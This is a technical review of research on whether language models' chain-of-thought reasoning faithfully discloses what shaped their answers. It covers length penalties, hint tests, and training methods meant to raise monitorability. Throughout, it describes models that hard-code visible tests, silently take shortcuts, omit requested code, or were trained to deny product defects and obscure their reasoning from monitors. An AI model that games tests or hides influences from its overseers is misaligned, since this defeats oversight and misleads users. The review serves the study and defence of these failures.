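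The relative penalty applies only to correct answers. If it applied to wrong ones too, the shortest answer in a group of four wrong ones would get the highest reward, and the model could learn to give up quickly. This plausibly explains why penalties on correct answers alone tend to be more stable, although *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes the mechanism as an open question.

Other designs charge a fixed price. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) subtracts 0.5 times the response's length as a share of the maximum, so a hard problem that needs long reasoning pays more than an easy one. A gentler option charges only for length near the maximum. With a maximum of *L* tokens and a buffer of *B* tokens before it, one can write the extra reward term as

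$$R_{\text{length}}(o)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } |o|\le L-B\\[4pt] -\dfrac{|o|-(L-B)}{B} & \text{if } L-B<|o|\le L\\[4pt] -1 & \text{if } |o|>L\end{cases}$$

If *L* is 8,192 and *B* is 2,048, a response of 6,000 tokens pays nothing and one of 7,168 tokens pays 0.5.

A hard cap has no gradual part. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, cut each response at *L* tokens before checking it:

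$$R(o;L)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens contain a correct final answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The cap fell in stages from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. Over four mathematics benchmarks, the average response from a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation fell from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, while accuracy rose from 56.8% to 57.4%. Responses from QwQ-32B, a larger model that had already been through reinforcement learning, fell from 8,763 tokens to 4,494, and accuracy dropped by about three points. The smaller model still averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME problems, so it had not simply learned to stop at the final training cap of 2,000.

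Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a length cap in *DLER* to cut output by more than 70%. They argue that accuracy losses under such caps come from poor optimisation, and that fixing them doesn't require a more sophisticated penalty.

### Two opposed predictions

One prediction is that a model under pressure to be brief will leave out what influenced its answer, because mentioning a hint uses tokens without making the answer more correct. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline.

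The opposite prediction is that the model will drop filler and keep the informative reasoning. Much of a long response comes after the answer has settled, so the model can cut a lot before losing anything informative. In one example from *ThinkPrune*, the tokens used to understand the question fell from 453 to 166 and those used for checking fell from 991 to 324, while the model's answer changed from wrong to right. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had also found that shorter responses tended to be more faithful, but a correlation across responses doesn't show what training for brevity would do.

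The reward formula gives some idea of the incentives. In the four-rollout example, adding a 20-token admission to the 2,000-token response would lower its reward by about 0.0024, while adding a 500-token recheck would lower it by about 0.06. Dropping the recheck therefore avoids a much larger penalty, but a recheck sometimes corrects a wrong answer. An admission never does, so nothing in the reward offsets its penalty. Under a hard cap, the admission doesn't lower the reward unless it pushes the answer past the limit.

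These incentives directly affect disclosure only if the training prompts contain something to disclose. Ordinary maths problems don't contain hints, so training on them can't reward or punish a model for disclosing hints. Any change on a hint test must then come from habits that carry over from maths to other questions, and it's hard to predict which habits will.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

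In 2026, Luc Feron and a collaborator tested these predictions during a two-week research sprint. They trained Qwen3-4B and NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B on about 2,400 maths problems with the relative penalty, then tested them with hints on 5,000 MMLU questions. They took several kinds of hint from Anthropic's set, which ranges from a remark about a Stanford professor's view to a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer. When either model switched to the hinted option, its reasoning disclosed that it had relied on the hint more often with a stronger penalty and with more training steps.

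Feron and the collaborator present this as a disagreement with Arora and Zanette, who they say found that length penalties lower faithfulness. The May 2025 version of Arora and Zanette's paper reports accuracy and length but doesn't test faithfulness, so the claim that penalties lower it relies here on Feron's account and on a replication that Feron and the collaborator ran.

For the replication, they took the models Arora and Zanette trained and scored the same kind of hint test in two ways. By their description, the original method searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". Scoring by mentions, they matched the original results within the margin of error for all but one model. They then had a language model judge whether the reasoning described the answer as dependent on the hint. By that standard, faithfulness rose as the length penalty increased, for every kind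 of hint.

The difference lies in sentences like "the professor thinks it's B, but I should work this out for myself". A keyword search counts that as disclosure, and the stricter judge doesn't. Invented figures for 100 switched cases show how the two scores can move in opposite directions:

| | Says it relied on the hint | Mentions the hint only in passing | Score for mentions | Score for reliance |
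|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 20 | 40 | 60% | 20% |
| After the penalty | 35 | 10 | 45% | 35% |

I think the reliance score is the better measure of faithfulness. In a switched case, a model that says it will work independently and then gives the professor's answer has misdescribed what it did, yet the keyword search scores it as faithful. A passing mention of the hint still has some value for monitoring, because it shows that the model noticed the hint. A penalty that removes such mentions could therefore make reasoning more faithful but slightly less useful for monitoring.

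The measured rates also changed considerably depending on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt, and the two researchers had to try several positions before they could reproduce the earlier figures. They mostly used the middle, which is common in other work and changed the most answers. The two sets of results differ in level mainly because of the hint's position, and in direction because of the scoring rule.

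### Is the gain just shorter text?

Shorter responses might already have been more faithful before training, in which case a penalised model would score higher just by writing more of them. To check, Feron and the collaborator sorted Qwen3-4B's switched cases into length bands and measured the faithfulness rate in each band before training. They then calculated what the overall rate would have been if each band had kept its rate and only the mix of lengths had changed.

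Suppose the original model is faithful in 60% of its short responses and 40% of its long ones, and writes equal numbers of each, so its overall rate is 50%. If training raises the share of short responses to 90% and changes nothing else, the overall rate should become 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%. If the trained model actually scores 70%, the shift in length accounts for 8 points of the 20-point gain and leaves 12 unexplained.

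For the model with the strongest penalty, about 59% of the real gain was unexplained in this sense. At a given length, models trained with a stronger penalty were also faithful more often, so the penalty did more than make the model produce its shorter kinds of response more often.

The calculation compares the trained model with Qwen3-4B before any reinforcement learning. The studies of training on correct answers showed that disclosure often rises early in training without any length penalty, and that rise would count towards the 59%. Repeating the calculation with the α = 0 model as the baseline would separate this rise from the effect of the length penalty.

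Training can also change which questions are in the switched set. If the penalty made the model's answers more consistent, fewer would switch by chance, and the score would rise even if the model disclosed real influences no more often.

A second test avoids part of this problem. After the model had answered, the two researchers asked whether the hint had been a significant input, wording the question once so that "yes" was the admission and once so that "no" was. The penalised model admitted to using the hint more often than the original model did. It still did so when given reasoning written by the original model, so the difference didn't come only from its own reasoning. However, a model that has become more likely to say "the professor influenced me" may not be any more accurate about whether that's true.

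The pair have no convincing explanation for the gain. They measured backtracking by counting the word "wait". In training, the longest correct rollouts backtracked more often per token than the shortest ones, so the penalty discouraged backtracking. Yet among responses of the same length to questions with the professor's hint, those with more backtracking were more often faithful. The pair speculate that a model sometimes alternates between the correct option and the hinted one until it decides by citing the hint. That wouldn't explain why a penalty that reduces backtracking overall should help.

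### Shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't announce

The same penalty made Qwen3-4B take shortcuts on other tasks. Feron and the collaborator gave it a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelt word and asked it to count the spelling mistakes. The original model usually checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with α = 0.4, accuracy fell to 84%. In half of its failures, the trained model checked the text a paragraph at a time and found no mistakes. With 100 attempts per model, the ten-point drop is about 2.3 standard errors, so it's probably real, but its size is uncertain.

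A monitor could detect this shortcut because the model selected its method at the start of its reasoning and then visibly followed it. Telling the model to work step by step made it use the old method again.

The other case is more worrying because a language model that read the reasoning couldn't detect that the answer would be incomplete. The two researchers asked for a piece of code to be reorganised and returned in full. On two of the tasks, their most heavily penalised model made the requested change correctly but often stopped copying out the rest of the code. Performance recovered when the researchers rearranged the tasks so that the later code also needed an edit. They conclude that the model skipped work only when it had to copy existing code.

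The penalty counted tokens in the final answer as well as the reasoning, so it directly rewarded leaving code out. Penalising only reasoning tokens would remove that incentive. The case still shows that a model can get better at disclosing hints while picking up a habit that its reasoning doesn't disclose. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, the penalised models also gave more refusals without an explanation and fewer with one, which leaves the reader less informed even if the decision is the same.

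By contrast, a judge found no clear change in made-up facts, confusion, tone or amount of information on 100 ordinary chat prompts. This comparison covered only the answers.

### Caps during training

Xiong and colleagues varied the maximum response length while training the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation on mathematics. They then measured g-mean² on several kinds of test questions:

| Cap during training | Mathematics | Code | Science | General | Average |
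|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The tightest cap gave the highest average score, although the models trained with looser caps were slightly more accurate. The tightest cap's advantage in score is clear in mathematics and code, but on general questions the three scores are almost equal and barely above the 0.25 that a monitor could reach by guessing. Xiong and colleagues suggest that longer training responses encourage diffuse or redundant reasoning, which is harder to monitor.

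A tight cap also changes which problems the model learns from. If a problem needs 6,000 tokens, every rollout fails under a cap of 4,096 and the problem drops out of training. So the run with the tightest cap effectively trained on easier problems. Xiong and colleagues got much lower scores after training on hard problems, so difficulty could account for much of the difference between caps. One way to test this is to train all three models only on problems that the original model can solve within 4,096 tokens.

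It's also possible that the monitor finds a mention of the hint more easily in a short text. The reasoning would then be easier to monitor without being more faithful. That gain is still useful to someone who has to use a monitor, but a better monitor might shrink it.

Neither this experiment nor Feron's shows that answers depend more on the reasoning when it is shorter. In Yu and colleagues' puzzle experiments, shorter reasoning was associated with lower causal importance.

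### Why longer reasoning can still be easier to monitor

OpenAI compared the same model at different reasoning-effort settings, which users can choose, and found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. At low effort, a model may write so little that a monitor has nothing to read. Xiong and colleagues point out that their experiment instead changes the length allowed during training, which changes the model.

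An invented example shows that both findings can be true. The figures are the share of influenced answers whose reasoning discloses the influence:

| | Response of 500 tokens | Response of 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 60% |
| Model trained with a penalty | 65% | 80% |

Comparing effort settings can't show whether a length penalty raised or lowered disclosure. Suppose the original model usually writes 2,000 tokens with 60% disclosure, the penalised model usually writes 500 tokens with 65% disclosure, and each discloses more when it writes more. Training has then raised disclosure while cutting length by three quarters. If the penalised model's disclosure were instead 25% at its usual length and 45% at a longer one, longer reasoning would still be easier to monitor, but training would have lowered disclosure from 60% to 25%.

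If a length penalty has removed mostly filler, a developer may recover some monitorability by raising the effort setting afterwards, though the model will use more tokens. This may not work if the penalty has taught the model to leave out factors that influenced its answer.

*Monitoring Monitorability* also found that monitorability tended to rise with reasoning length over OpenAI's own training runs. Many other things change along with length in such a run, so the finding doesn't show what a length penalty would do. It still makes it unsafe to assume that the small-model results hold for frontier models.

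### What is settled, and what would decide the rest

Penalties and caps can remove about half of the reasoning on mathematics while reducing accuracy by a few points, and sometimes not at all. Moderate penalties on ordinary maths problems don't inevitably teach a model to conceal hints, since three small models became less likely to conceal them by a sensible measure. It also seems clear that counting only mentions of a hint can show the opposite effect from measuring whether the model admits relying on it.

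The results don't show what happens under stronger compression. The most heavily penalised model in Feron's study wrote about 15% as many tokens as the original, and the researchers couldn't shorten its responses much further without damaging its abilities. In all the Qwen3-4B versions they tested, faithfulness was highest at an intermediate response length, so a stronger penalty could make responses shorter than that and less faithful. In Arora and Zanette's idealised analysis, the best policy gives the shortest correct response to every question. If the model can answer a question without written reasoning, that response contains none. This matters more for frontier models, which can do more without writing anything down.

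The biggest gap concerns shortcuts that earn reward during training. A model trained only on maths problems never gets a higher reward for leaving out an influence. If the training prompts contained hints that earned reward, as in Anthropic's reward hacking experiments, a length penalty would give a response that used the hint silently a higher reward than an equally correct one that admitted it, because the admission adds length. The difference would be tiny for each response, but it would always favour omitting the admission.

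In a decisive experiment, researchers would train copies of one model on two sets of problems, one with useful hints and one without. On each set, they would compare no penalty, a relative penalty on reasoning tokens and a hard cap, with several runs of each. They would use only problems solvable within the cap and compare versions with similar accuracy. The experiment could build on *Reasoning under Pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which Xiong and colleagues cite as a study of length penalties and other training variants in controlled settings.

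Each model would then take the same hint tests, with the hint in several positions and separate scores for mentioning the hint and relying on it. Corruption tests would check whether the answer depends on the reasoning text. If brevity only removes filler, disclosure should not fall in any penalised run. If it teaches models to omit the hint, disclosure should fall most in the runs that combine a relative penalty with useful hints. Disclosure was already rare in Anthropic's reward hacking experiments, which had no such penalty, so this experiment would need a starting model that discloses hints often. Otherwise, it could not detect a fall.

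## Can faithfulness be trained for directly?

Length penalties change faithfulness only as a side effect. Developers could try to reward faithfulness directly, but no program can check whether reasoning is a true account of how a model reached its answer. They have to reward a measurable proxy instead, and training may raise the proxy without making the reasoning more faithful.

Suppose a model is rewarded for admitting a hint's influence, and the hint changes its answer in 30 of 100 cases. If the model writes "the professor's view influenced me" in all 100, it earns the full reward and a perfect score on a hint test, which counts only the 30 cases where the answer changed. A monitor that relied on these statements would also flag the other 70 cases, so g-mean² would be zero.

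### When the text reward and the task reward conflict

*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) classifies rewards on the reasoning text as aligned with, orthogonal to, or in conflict with the task reward.

Two rewards are aligned if text that earns one also helps earn the other. Yu and colleagues' reward for sufficient reasoning roughly meets this condition on puzzles where written steps help, and it left accuracy about the same.

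In coding, a reward for writing more is close to orthogonal to the reward for passing tests, since a program can pass after long or short reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, gave such a reward to a coding model that concealed its shortcuts. Its reasoning grew from 53 tokens to 233, but a monitor still caught only 3.9% of the shortcuts, up from 1.4%.

The rewards conflict if using a shortcut raises the task reward but mentioning it in the reasoning lowers the text reward. As *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* notes, earlier work at OpenAI found that penalising reasoning for its content can teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning.

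Whether two rewards conflict depends on both of them. A penalty for mentioning shortcuts does little harm if shortcuts never increase the task reward, but developers often don't know in advance which shortcuts will.

Rewarding a model when a monitor judges it accurately would avoid penalising honest admissions, but it requires labels for the behaviour being monitored. Anwar and colleagues report that *Reasoning under Pressure* found only limited and inconsistent gains from this approach, perhaps because a right-or-wrong verdict gives the model little information about what to change.

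### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues use neither labels nor a monitor. Their reward measures how much the reasoning reveals about the model's output beyond what the prompt already reveals. The formal quantity is conditional mutual information:

$$I(O;Z\mid X)=H(O\mid X)-H(O\mid X,Z)$$

*X* is the prompt, *Z* the reasoning and *O* the output. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a model answers B or C equally often, the entropy is 0.69. If its reasoning shifts the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the entropy falls by 0.37, to 0.33.

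GRPO already samples several rollouts per prompt, which makes the quantity cheap to estimate. The program takes each output *o<sub>i</sub>* and calculates its probability after every reasoning text in the group, including its own. If *p<sub>ik</sub>* is the probability of output *i* after reasoning text *k*, and the group has *n* rollouts, the reward is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\ln\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1}+p_{i2}+\dots+p_{in})/n}$$

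Suppose one of four rollouts gives the single-token answer B. B has a probability of 0.9 after that rollout's reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning in each of the other three. The average across all four is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10. If the reasoning in all four were so vague that B had a probability of 0.3 after each, the reward would be zero.

The comparison covers only rollouts for the same prompt, so the reward doesn't directly favour disclosing an influence that affects every rollout in the same way. If a professor's hint raises the probability of B to 0.95 after every text in the group, the reward is zero whether or not the reasoning mentions the professor. The reward is also zero for an easy question that the model always answers the same way.

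Earlier in 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, had used mutual information alongside task and monitor rewards, to stop reasoning from becoming less informative during training. They also proved a limit on what it can achieve. Let *Y* be the property that a monitor looks for, such as whether a program hard-codes its test answers. Then

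$$I(O;Z\mid X)=I(Y;Z\mid X)+I(O;Z\mid X,Y)$$

and reading the reasoning can raise the accuracy of an ideal monitor by at most √(2*I*(*Y*;*Z*|*X*)). If the reasoning carries 0.02 units of information about hard-coding, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. Training raises the left side of the equation, but the increase could fall entirely in the last term. The reasoning might reveal which algorithm the program will name in its comments, for example, and nothing about hard-coding.

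Another risk is that the model invents a private code. Because the model itself supplies the probabilities, text that only it can interpret would score as well as plain English. To discourage the model from giving old text new meanings, Anwar and colleagues limit how far its output after a given reasoning text may move from the original model's output after the same text. They measure the change by the χ² divergence, the sum of (*p* − *q*)²/*q* over possible outputs, where *p* is the new probability and *q* the old one. If a text used to lead to B or C equally often and now leads to B 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.64, which is within a limit of 1 but over a limit of 0.5.

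They also cap the reward within each group at its 75th percentile, so that training concentrates on the less informative texts.

### Three degraded models

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose reasoning had already become less useful to a monitor. One was GPT-OSS-120B after 200 steps of training with a length penalty. A language model judged whether GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning contained all the steps needed for the answer and whether a person could follow them. The combined score on GPQA-Diamond had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The small models trained with length penalties had disclosed hints more often, but disclosing hints is a different property from completeness and legibility.

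Training for mutual information recovered 56% of the loss on GPQA-Diamond, 42% on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME problems, while keeping 73% to 82% of the token savings. The paper's abstract describes the recovery across the three models as "most or all", which is generous for this model. A reward for length alone was also competitive here, so much of the gain may come from writing more.

The other two cases are more convincing. The first is the coding model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whose programs usually passed only the tests it could see. The second is a version of GPT-OSS-120B that plays a customer-support agent. It learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects and to make its reasoning less revealing.

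| | Before | Mutual information | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: programs that pass only the visible tests | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Coding: programs that also pass the hidden tests | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Coding: shortcuts the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Support: defects the model denies | 55.6% | 24.5% | 15.8% |
| Support: denials the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% | 38.8% |

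Undetected shortcuts in the coding task fell from about 85 per 100 programs to about 17, mostly because the model took fewer shortcuts. The monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts that remained. The length reward reduced denials too, but the support model then refused to answer in 67% of cases.

Anwar and colleagues call the change in behaviour "replacement". They use "revelation" for cases where the behaviour stays the same and the reasoning starts to show it. In the coding task, most of the improvement came from the trained model writing reasoning that the starting model would already have turned into correct code. This is welcome, but it is partly a change in what the model does rather than in how honestly it reports what it does.

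The compressed model's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 58.8% to 64.2%, still below the 77.9% it scored before compression. Without the constraint on outputs, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 27.4% instead of 46.6%, and the reasoning was almost four times as long. In the support task, by contrast, training without the constraint eliminated denials.

### Did the reasoning become more faithful?

A model could raise its mutual information by copying the answer into the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues found copied answers in 35% of the trained coding model's reasoning texts. When they deleted the copies, the monitor's detection rate fell only from 37.4% to 35.6%. They also replaced the reasoning on 50 GPQA questions with the bare answer, which scored barely higher than the original reasoning, so a model would gain little by copying.

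They then used two measures that weren't part of the reward. Causal importance, the measure from Yu and colleagues' experiments, rose from 0.022 to 0.135 for the coding model and from 0.034 to 0.094 for the support model. The second measure was how often a judge found that the output followed the plan in the reasoning, which rose from 6.8% to 78.6% for the coding model. Before training, that model had typically described a general algorithm and then written a program that hard-coded the visible tests.

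The agreement figures are better evidence than causal importance, which isn't fully independent of the reward because both rise when the output's probability depends on the text.

The method also helped a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation that hadn't been degraded first. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor read part of the reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be safe. After training, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, and the reasoning got shorter. Causal importance didn't improve on this kind of task, but the reasoning contained fewer false leads. Among partial texts that preceded safe answers, the share containing a plan to comply with the request fell from 69% to 24%.

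### Changing the update instead of the reward

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* changes which parts of the computation the reward trains, without changing the reward itself. The aim is for information from the prompt to reach the answer only through the reasoning. The reasoning should be sufficient to determine the answer, complete, so that the prompt adds nothing further about the answer, and necessary, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer.

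To estimate completeness and necessity, the program measures how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each token's internal representation. Write *g<sub>t</sub>* for the sensitivity to token *t*. The prompt's share of the total should be low and the reasoning's share high:

$$\text{direct effect}=\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{prompt}}g_t}{\sum_{t}g_t},\qquad \text{necessity}=\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{reasoning}}g_t}{\sum_{t}g_t}$$

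If the sensitivities add up to 30 for the prompt, 60 for the reasoning and 10 for the answer, the direct effect is 0.3 and the necessity is 0.6. Because these are sums over tokens, padding the reasoning could raise its necessity by adding terms. As a check, the paper compared two models on switched hint-test cases. Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint's influence in 89.4% of them and a 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation did so in 54.3%. The measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but this is weak validation because a random ranking of two models would be correct half the time.

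The paper tests four changes to the update:

- Update Mask stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the program calculates the update.
- Gradient Mask leaves that calculation unchanged but blocks learning along the same connections.
- CoT Gradient lets only the positions of reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's representation of the prompt during the update, which makes a direct route from prompt to answer less reliable.

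In the arithmetic experiment where copying a hint earned reward 75% of the time, all four changes made the hint's value appear more often in the reasoning. CoT Gradient also made the model more accurate when the hint was wrong. However, this measure also counts cases where the model copies the hint and writes its answer at the end of the reasoning without saying where the value came from. A more informative test compared how the answer changed when the hint's value was altered in the prompt or in the reasoning. Under ordinary training, altering the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. Under CoT Gradient and the two masks, altering the reasoning had at least about as much effect as altering the prompt.

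The second task was repairing faulty code, with a reward for passing visible tests. Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters learned to hard-code the expected outputs. The smaller model passed nearly all visible tests but only about 32% of hidden ones with every method. The reasoning almost never showed the hard-coding with ordinary training or Gradient Mask, but often did with the other three methods, usually because the model drafted the hard-coded program there. A monitor can easily recognise such a draft, even though it isn't an admission. A language-model judge confirmed the difference between the two groups of methods.

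These two tasks matter because the shortcut earned reward during training, and models in Anthropic's reward hacking experiments disclosed shortcuts least often under that condition. The methods made the shortcut more visible but didn't remove the incentive to take it.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary maths problems and introduced wrong hints only in testing. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training in accuracy, and both versions of the model followed the hints about equally often. Among the answers that followed a hint, explicit acknowledgements of the hint became rarer under ordinary training but stayed steady under CoT Gradient. The hint's value appeared in about 90% of the CoT Gradient model's reasoning.

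Reasoning can meet the definition of completeness and still hide an influence. In the earlier triangle example, the reasoning gave a hypotenuse of 15 without mentioning the professor's remark that led to it. It still counts as complete, because it determines the answer and the prompt adds nothing further. Mutual information has the same gap, since both measures cover the link between the reasoning and the answer, not what shaped the reasoning.

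### Two methods called FaithRL

Two unrelated papers from February 2026 each call their method FaithRL. Both reward individual steps and use "faithful" largely to mean that supplied documents support the text. A document can fully support a step even if the model knew the answer from memory and never used that step.

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, trained models on questions that require combining facts from several documents. The dataset lists the evidence each question needs, and a verifier model checks whether each step uses only that evidence. Training raises the probability of only the supported steps in rollouts with a positive advantage, and lowers the probability of only the unsupported steps in rollouts with a negative advantage. A lucky guess therefore no longer reinforces the unsupported steps before it, as it would if every token received equal credit.

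The answer reward also discourages guessing. If the untrained model is right at a rate *x*<sub>0</sub> and gives false answers at a rate *y*<sub>0</sub>, a right answer receives a reward of *y*<sub>0</sub>, a false one receives −*x*<sub>0</sub>, and "I don't know" in response to an answerable question receives zero. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model started with rates of 54.1% and 32.8% on the training dataset. At those rates, answering an answerable question has a positive expected reward only if the model's chance of being right exceeds 0.541/(0.541 + 0.328), or 62%.

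Averaged over three test sets, this Llama model gave 84.3% right answers and 9.8% false ones, compared with 80.7% and 16.1% under GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, right answers stayed at about 82%, while false ones fell from 14.4% to 7.3%. The share of supported steps rose from 51% to 83% during the Qwen model's training, but the method directly rewards supported steps. Grade-school maths was a better test because it wasn't in the training data. There, a judge could match 68% of the steps in correct answers to a reference solution, compared with 52% under GRPO. The step filter worked well only when combined with the answer reward. On its own, it cut the Qwen model's right answers from 82.8% to 77.8%.

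*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents the other FaithRL, which is designed for small reasoning models and doesn't need a list of the required evidence. An existing classifier checks each sentence of the reasoning against the supplied passage. If the final answer is right, each supported sentence earns 1 and each unsupported one earns −1. When the classifier finds an unsupported sentence, the program also cuts the reasoning there and has the model continue from the supported part. Both versions share the reasoning before the cut, so a difference in their rewards reflects what came after it.

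A model can easily write supported sentences by restating the passage, so the method penalizes uninformative text to limit this kind of reward hacking.

Nie and colleagues first tested a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of R1 on questions about news articles. The articles supported 67% of its answers, but only 6% of its reasoning texts had support for every sentence. After training with their method, the share of supported answers across five datasets was 79.8%, compared with 77.3% under GRPO, and a score for overlap with the correct answer was 62.3, compared with 38.7. GRPO had lowered that score from the untrained model's 44.9, so the method's advantage in accuracy is smaller over the untrained model than over GRPO.

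### Rewarding agreement between reasoning and answer

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, studied models that answer questions about images. They define faithfulness as agreement between the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer, so reasoning that concludes "the car faces left" before the answer "right" is unfaithful. This definition still counts reasoning invented to fit the answer as faithful.

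In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning raised accuracy, but agreement tended to fall as training continued. Adding misleading captions to the training data made the models harder to mislead but did not stop this decline. Rewarding agreement restored it, but when the researchers combined that reward with the misleading captions, training became unstable, the models could end up relying on shortcuts, and they gained little resistance to misleading text.

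A likely reason is that a model can make its reasoning and answer agree without using the image. A model that repeats a false caption in its reasoning and answers accordingly is still consistent. The agreement reward must therefore be combined with another signal that makes the reasoning depend on the right information.

### What the methods need and what they improve

| Method | Needs beyond a task reward | Accuracy | Gains on measures outside the training signal |
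|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, added rewards | A verifier, or extra forced answers | About level | Rewarding one of their two measures generally raised the other |
| Yu and colleagues, imitation first | Expert solutions | Rose | Both measures rose |
| Anwar and colleagues | Extra scoring of outputs, but no task reward | Mostly level or higher | Agreement rose in four of five settings, causal importance in two |
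| *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, CoT Gradient | Changes to the training code | Level on maths | Hint use stayed visible when hints appeared only in testing |
| Gui and colleagues | Lists of evidence and a verifier | Level or higher | More steps matched reference solutions in maths |
| Nie and colleagues | Source passages and a classifier | Higher | A separate judge found more answers supported |

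Methods that need annotated evidence or source passages suit questions about documents. They help little with a coding agent's hidden shortcut, because there is no passage to check the reasoning against. Expert solutions can teach a model to write usable steps, but someone has to supply them for each kind of task.

Mutual information and CoT Gradient are more general, since neither requires anyone to name the misbehaviour in advance. Anwar and colleagues score every output after every reasoning text in its group, which takes a lot of computation when groups are large or agents take many steps. CoT Gradient adds computation to each update but doesn't need an extra model. The two attention masks use so much memory on long texts that the researchers couldn't apply them in the maths experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model.

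There is fairly good evidence that training can bring a model's reasoning and output into closer agreement, at least in models with up to 120 billion parameters. The evidence that it can make models disclose what shaped their reasoning is weaker. A useful next test would be to train one model with each method on tasks where a hint earns reward, then count how often the model states in its reasoning that its answer relied on the hint, and how often that statement is false. Ordinary reinforcement learning should follow, because Anwar and colleagues leave open whether their gains would persist through it.

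## How can one test whether a reasoning style is learned performance?

A model trained by reinforcement learning may write "Wait, let me check" after nearly every answer. To find out whether this is an empty mannerism that training has taught it, one has to ask about both origin and function. Did this training objective teach the style, and does the answer depend on it? The answers combine in four ways:

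| | The answer depends on the style | The answer doesn't depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training taught the style | Writing out slopes and line equations to find an orthocentre | Rechecking learned from examples full of rechecks |
| Training didn't teach it | Step-by-step algebra that a prompt brings out | "Awkward silence" in a base model's solution |

The orthocentre case comes from Yu and colleagues' puzzle experiments, where reinforcement learning taught a small model to write out the geometry, and its answers came to depend on what it wrote. The algebra case comes from 2023 tests by Lanham and colleagues, whose assistant got 28% of algebra word problems right when it answered directly and 43% when a prompt asked for steps. RLHF had trained it for chat, but it wrote the steps because the prompt asked for them, and it doesn't seem to have learned to do so from a reward for solving such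 problems.

The rechecking case comes from the imitation experiment by Kang and colleagues, in which additional rechecking contributed only 0.3 points of the accuracy that models gained from imitating longer reasoning. The last case is a base model's solution to a problem about Pascal's triangle, which contains the words "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking". The model had not learned to write this through reinforcement learning, and deleting "\*awkward silence\*" would presumably not change the answer.

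Learned performance is a reasoning style that training taught and that the answer doesn't depend on (the top right of the table). Most evidence addresses only one of these conditions. For example, a probe that reads the answer early helps show whether the answer depends on the style, but not whether training taught it. Any conclusion also applies only to the objective, model and problems tested, since checking an answer may be useless on easy questions and valuable on hard ones.

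### What the base model already writes

The easiest way to test where a reasoning style came from is to look for it before reinforcement learning begins. Liu and colleagues found "Aha" and "wait" in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base, which showed that R1-Zero's training had not introduced these words. Training could still have made them more common, so it is useful to compare how often they appear before and after it.

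Self-reflection is hard to count by keyword. Liu and colleagues searched for 15 expressions such as "recheck" and "think again", and left out "wait" because it produced too many false positives. Even "check again" produced a false positive in one response, which was only describing how to try the next value of a variable. They also had GPT-4o mini judge each response, and counted self-reflection only where the judge and the keyword search agreed. Model families tend to use different expressions (Llama models often write "think again"), so a list made for one family can undercount self-reflection in another.

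Response length matters even more. In the same study, the average correct response grew from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and the average incorrect one grew from 1,039 to 8,206. A model that reflected at the same rate per word would therefore reflect about eight times as often per response. DeepSeek-AI reported a five- to sevenfold rise in reflective words, which is no larger than that. The two measurements used different questions and starting points, so they can't be combined directly, but it remains unclear how much of the rise came from denser reflection and how much from longer responses. Counting reflective words per 1,000 tokens would control for length.

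The prompt can also distort the baseline. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another base model, solved 69.0% of MATH-500 problems when given only the question and none when Liu and colleagues wrapped the question in R1-Zero's template. If the model is then trained with that template, a style might seem new even though the base model would have used it with a different prompt. It is safer to sample the base model with several prompts, including the one under which it answers best.

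A base model may also have picked up a style from other models' reasoning posted online. Finding the style before reinforcement learning therefore shows only that reinforcement learning didn't create it.

### Changing one term of the objective

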